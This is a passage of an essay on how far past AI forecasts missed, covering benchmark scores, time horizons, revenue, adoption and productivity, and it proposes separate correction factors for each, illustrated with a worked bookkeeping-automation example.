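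The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later. The two groups disagree largely about what high test scores mean, and predicting the scores can't settle that.

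By October 2026 the typical forecast of AI progress looked much too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public with about eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little.

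Benjamin Todd also published forecasts, which were more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

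He blames two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the acceleration didn't last. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. When a low score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 people, made a similar compromise in January 2026. The old trend implied that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a faster trend. Less than two months later, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra considered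 the January forecast much too conservative.

Panels had the same trouble with the stricter 80 percent standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a survey launched on 20 April 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected a time horizon of 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. Todd dates the first 3-hour result to the month the survey launched.

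The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Williams reports that AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of the seven in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers had predicted about thirty years and it took less than two, a stretch factor of about 0.06. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

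Forecasts about the wider economy did much better. In March 2025 Todd correctly expected most of it to carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters agreed that large effects on GDP and employment would not appear by now. This was fairly easy to predict, because eighteen months is a short time for a national economy to change, and even people who expect AI to transform everything usually expect that to happen later. But the same people underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Since they were right about jobs, no single correction applied to all their forecasts would have made them accurate.

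### Why one correction for everything fails

The simplest correction we could take from the old forecasts is to double the time each one allowed, which would move Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2059. Given what AI can already do in mathematics, another 33 years is hard to defend for intellectual work, though it is easier to imagine for physical work.

Correcting every forecast by the researchers' error about mathematics would be just as silly. With a stretch factor of 0.06, an economic boom predicted for ten years from now would start in about seven months.

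The tendency to underestimate progress on tests and overestimate other trends also predates the latest AI models. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes forecasts for the following year, also did better on some subjects than others. Of its 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 33 were right (48 percent), 13 partly right and 23 wrong. In a breakdown of the first 59, with half credit for those partly right, forecasts about the AI industry's products and companies scored 75 percent and those about research 63 percent. Investment and geopolitics scored only 38 percent, but each had just four forecasts. The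 report grades its own forecasts and attributes most of its misses to timing.

### Separate corrections, and an example

Each link in an AI forecast should therefore be corrected separately. The figures below are judgements based on a thin record, and readers can substitute their own.

For forecasts of AI ability, a stretch factor between 0.8 and 1.5 covers the results of *AI 2027* so far. That range suits bold forecasts that extend a measured trend for a few years. The typical expert or panel forecast from the same period needs a factor below 1, because it predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts about physical work need a larger factor, because robots have fallen much further behind their forecasts than language models have.

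Forecasts of adoption deserve more caution, even though generative AI spread quickly at first. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after its introduction. Only 20 percent used personal computers three years after their introduction. But these figures don't measure how much people relied on the technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of all American working hours in late 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of generative AI as "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using it in most of the occupations and tasks where it has caught on.

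Several of Kurzweil's forecasts about everyday use have stretch factors between 2 and 3, which is a reasonable starting range for AI adoption. That range may be too pessimistic for software that people can open on a phone they already own.

Promises of prosperity need a lower probability instead of a later date, because waiting doesn't correct a mistake about a technology's effects. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but it employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect magazine. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

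Evidence of a general gain is also weak. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that workers reported saving time equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. If they used all of that time to produce more, productivity would rise once, by about as much as it grows in an ordinary year. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI raising productivity growth, and no financial payoff for American companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This is one economist's reading, but so far it fits the forecasts of small effects.

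Side effects need a correction in the other direction. The old optimists said little about harms, so the reader should add some that the forecaster left out and estimate how likely they are. Even worried forecasters can underestimate a risk. The 421 people in the 2025 survey gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and it did. But the reader shouldn't assume the worst about everything, since the same group greatly overestimated how many Americans would consider technology the country's main problem.

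Suppose a software company predicts in December 2026 that AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's whole job by December 2028. The company allows two more years for adoption, expecting most small firms to use the AI by December 2030 and so halve their spending on bookkeeping.

Multiplying the first interval by 1.1 to 1.5 puts the ability between early 2029 and the start of 2030. Multiplying the second by 2 to 3 gives four to six years for adoption, so most small firms would be using it at some point between early 2033 and the start of 2036. We can then estimate the chance of each claim, supposing that the ones above it have come true:

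| Claim | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the whole job | 80% | 95% |
| Most small firms use it | 20% | 60% |
| It halves their bookkeeping costs | 40% | 50% |
| Errors and fraud don't cancel the saving | 80% | 80% |
| All four | 5% | 23% |

The last row is the product of the four above it. For 2030, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.05.

Whether AI will be able to do the job gets most of the attention but hardly affects this forecast. Certainty that it could do so by 2030 would raise the overall chance only from about 5 to 6 percent. Doubling the chance of adoption would double the overall chance. Extending the deadline by five years would make adoption much more likely but would raise the chance of the saving much less, because firms might buy more elaborate bookkeeping instead of spending less.

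### How many surprises were there?

The record since 2020 contains fewer independent cases than it seems. Todd lists five measures on which the typical forecast was too low: two tests, the time horizon, the share of work tasks done with AI's help, and revenue. If forecasters had no bias, all five results would beat the forecasts once in 32 times if they were independent, but half the time if a single cause, such as unexpectedly good language models, moved them all together.

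The true figure is somewhere in between. Epoch AI notes that scores on the tests in its survey tend to rise together, and better models also attract more customers. Kurzweil's many statements about 2009 are not independent either, since he based most of them on one trend. Neither record can support a precise correction, so the ranges above are wide. A slowdown in language model progress could also make several of the recent forecasts look too fast at once.

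Forecasters' own records are some help in judging their new forecasts. Williams points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. That scenario is a better guide to his next forecast than Kurzweil's mistakes are, though two scenarios by one author are a small sample.

### Forecasters with money at stake

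Executives who predict rapid progress in AI are often raising money for it, so it's reasonable to suspect them of exaggerating. Todd found that they exaggerated only a little about what AI would be able to do. Someone who assumed that whatever executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months (a stretch factor of 1 to 3) would have been fairly accurate.

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that collects prominent predictions, gives a much harsher result. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that only one of the five predictions it had settled by September came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its 20 percent is not a fair hit rate for executives. The two findings are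 also compatible. A six-month forecast that comes true a year late is a miss under a strict deadline, but only a small error for somebody planning ten years ahead. On a ten-year forecast, however, a stretch factor of 3 would mean a twenty-year delay.

Financial interests probably distort promises of distant benefits more than claims about what a model can do now. Outsiders can test a model within days of its release, which limits how far a company can exaggerate the model's abilities. Nobody can check a promise of general abundance until many years later, and companies have little reason to advertise possible harms. *Wired*'s claims about the future grew wilder around the time its owner was trying to sell shares. A financial interest is therefore a better reason to lower the probability of a promised benefit than to change the date by which a model is forecast to reach a test score.

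### Test scores and useful work

A model can also be less useful than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. On 1 September, an estimate based on benchmarks put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratio was lower but still large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

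One reason is that testers need tasks that a computer can mark, and these are tidier than most real work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Naam also considers the criticism that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible, which would narrow the gap. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent reliability.

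We can convert this gap into a delay, as with Kurzweil's hardware shortfall. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, as fast as in recent benchmark results, useful work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. If it doubled every seven months, the lag would be nearly three years. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026, so the lag may be growing.

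Revenue is the best evidence against this objection. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, already more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. Customers are presumably paying for useful work rather than high exam scores. But revenue measures adoption, not prosperity, and a company can spend heavily on AI for years before it knows whether the investment was worthwhile.

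### Will AI spread like electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the history of technology is a good guide to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls even electricity and the internet "normal". They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and people and companies then adopt them. The last stage, diffusion, includes the changes in organisations, laws and habits that let a technology transform the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest effects to take decades.

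Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why the later stages can hold back the earlier ones. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any person in history after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's driverless cars took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. A program can play millions of games overnight, but a company has to let AI deal with its customers to learn how well it handles them.

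Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology fits the evidence on adoption well, but it is hard to refute, partly because a forecast that effects will take decades cannot be shown wrong in 2026. In a later guide on their AI as Normal Technology site, they wrote that their thesis is a way of understanding cause and effect, not a set of particular impacts, and that many readers find it almost tautological.

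With Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, while organisations change more slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows one major exception, a sudden break such as AI improving itself. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Critics think the whole debate depends on the exception. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions adapt slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show only that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect,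 not that it will go in a different direction.

An AI company that builds a model for AI research can use it the same week, without waiting for a hospital or a school to reorganise. If AI speeds up progress at these companies, as METR's estimate suggests, its abilities could improve much faster than other organisations adopt it, which would make a single discount on AI forecasts even less useful.

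AI might also speed up its own adoption. It could move a company's old records into a new system, train the staff, or use the same screens and forms that people do, so that nobody would have to redesign them. The rapid early spread of chatbots doesn't show that this is happening, since most users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. AI also can't resolve questions of medical licensing or legal liability on its own. But some obstacles are weaker than they seem, as the sudden spread of remote medical visits in 2020 showed.

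In the bookkeeping example, if AI did enough of the work of switching to raise the chance of adoption by 2030 from 20 to 60 percent, the chance of all four claims coming true would triple, to about 15 percent. The company's promise would probably still fail, because bookkeeping would also have to become much cheaper.
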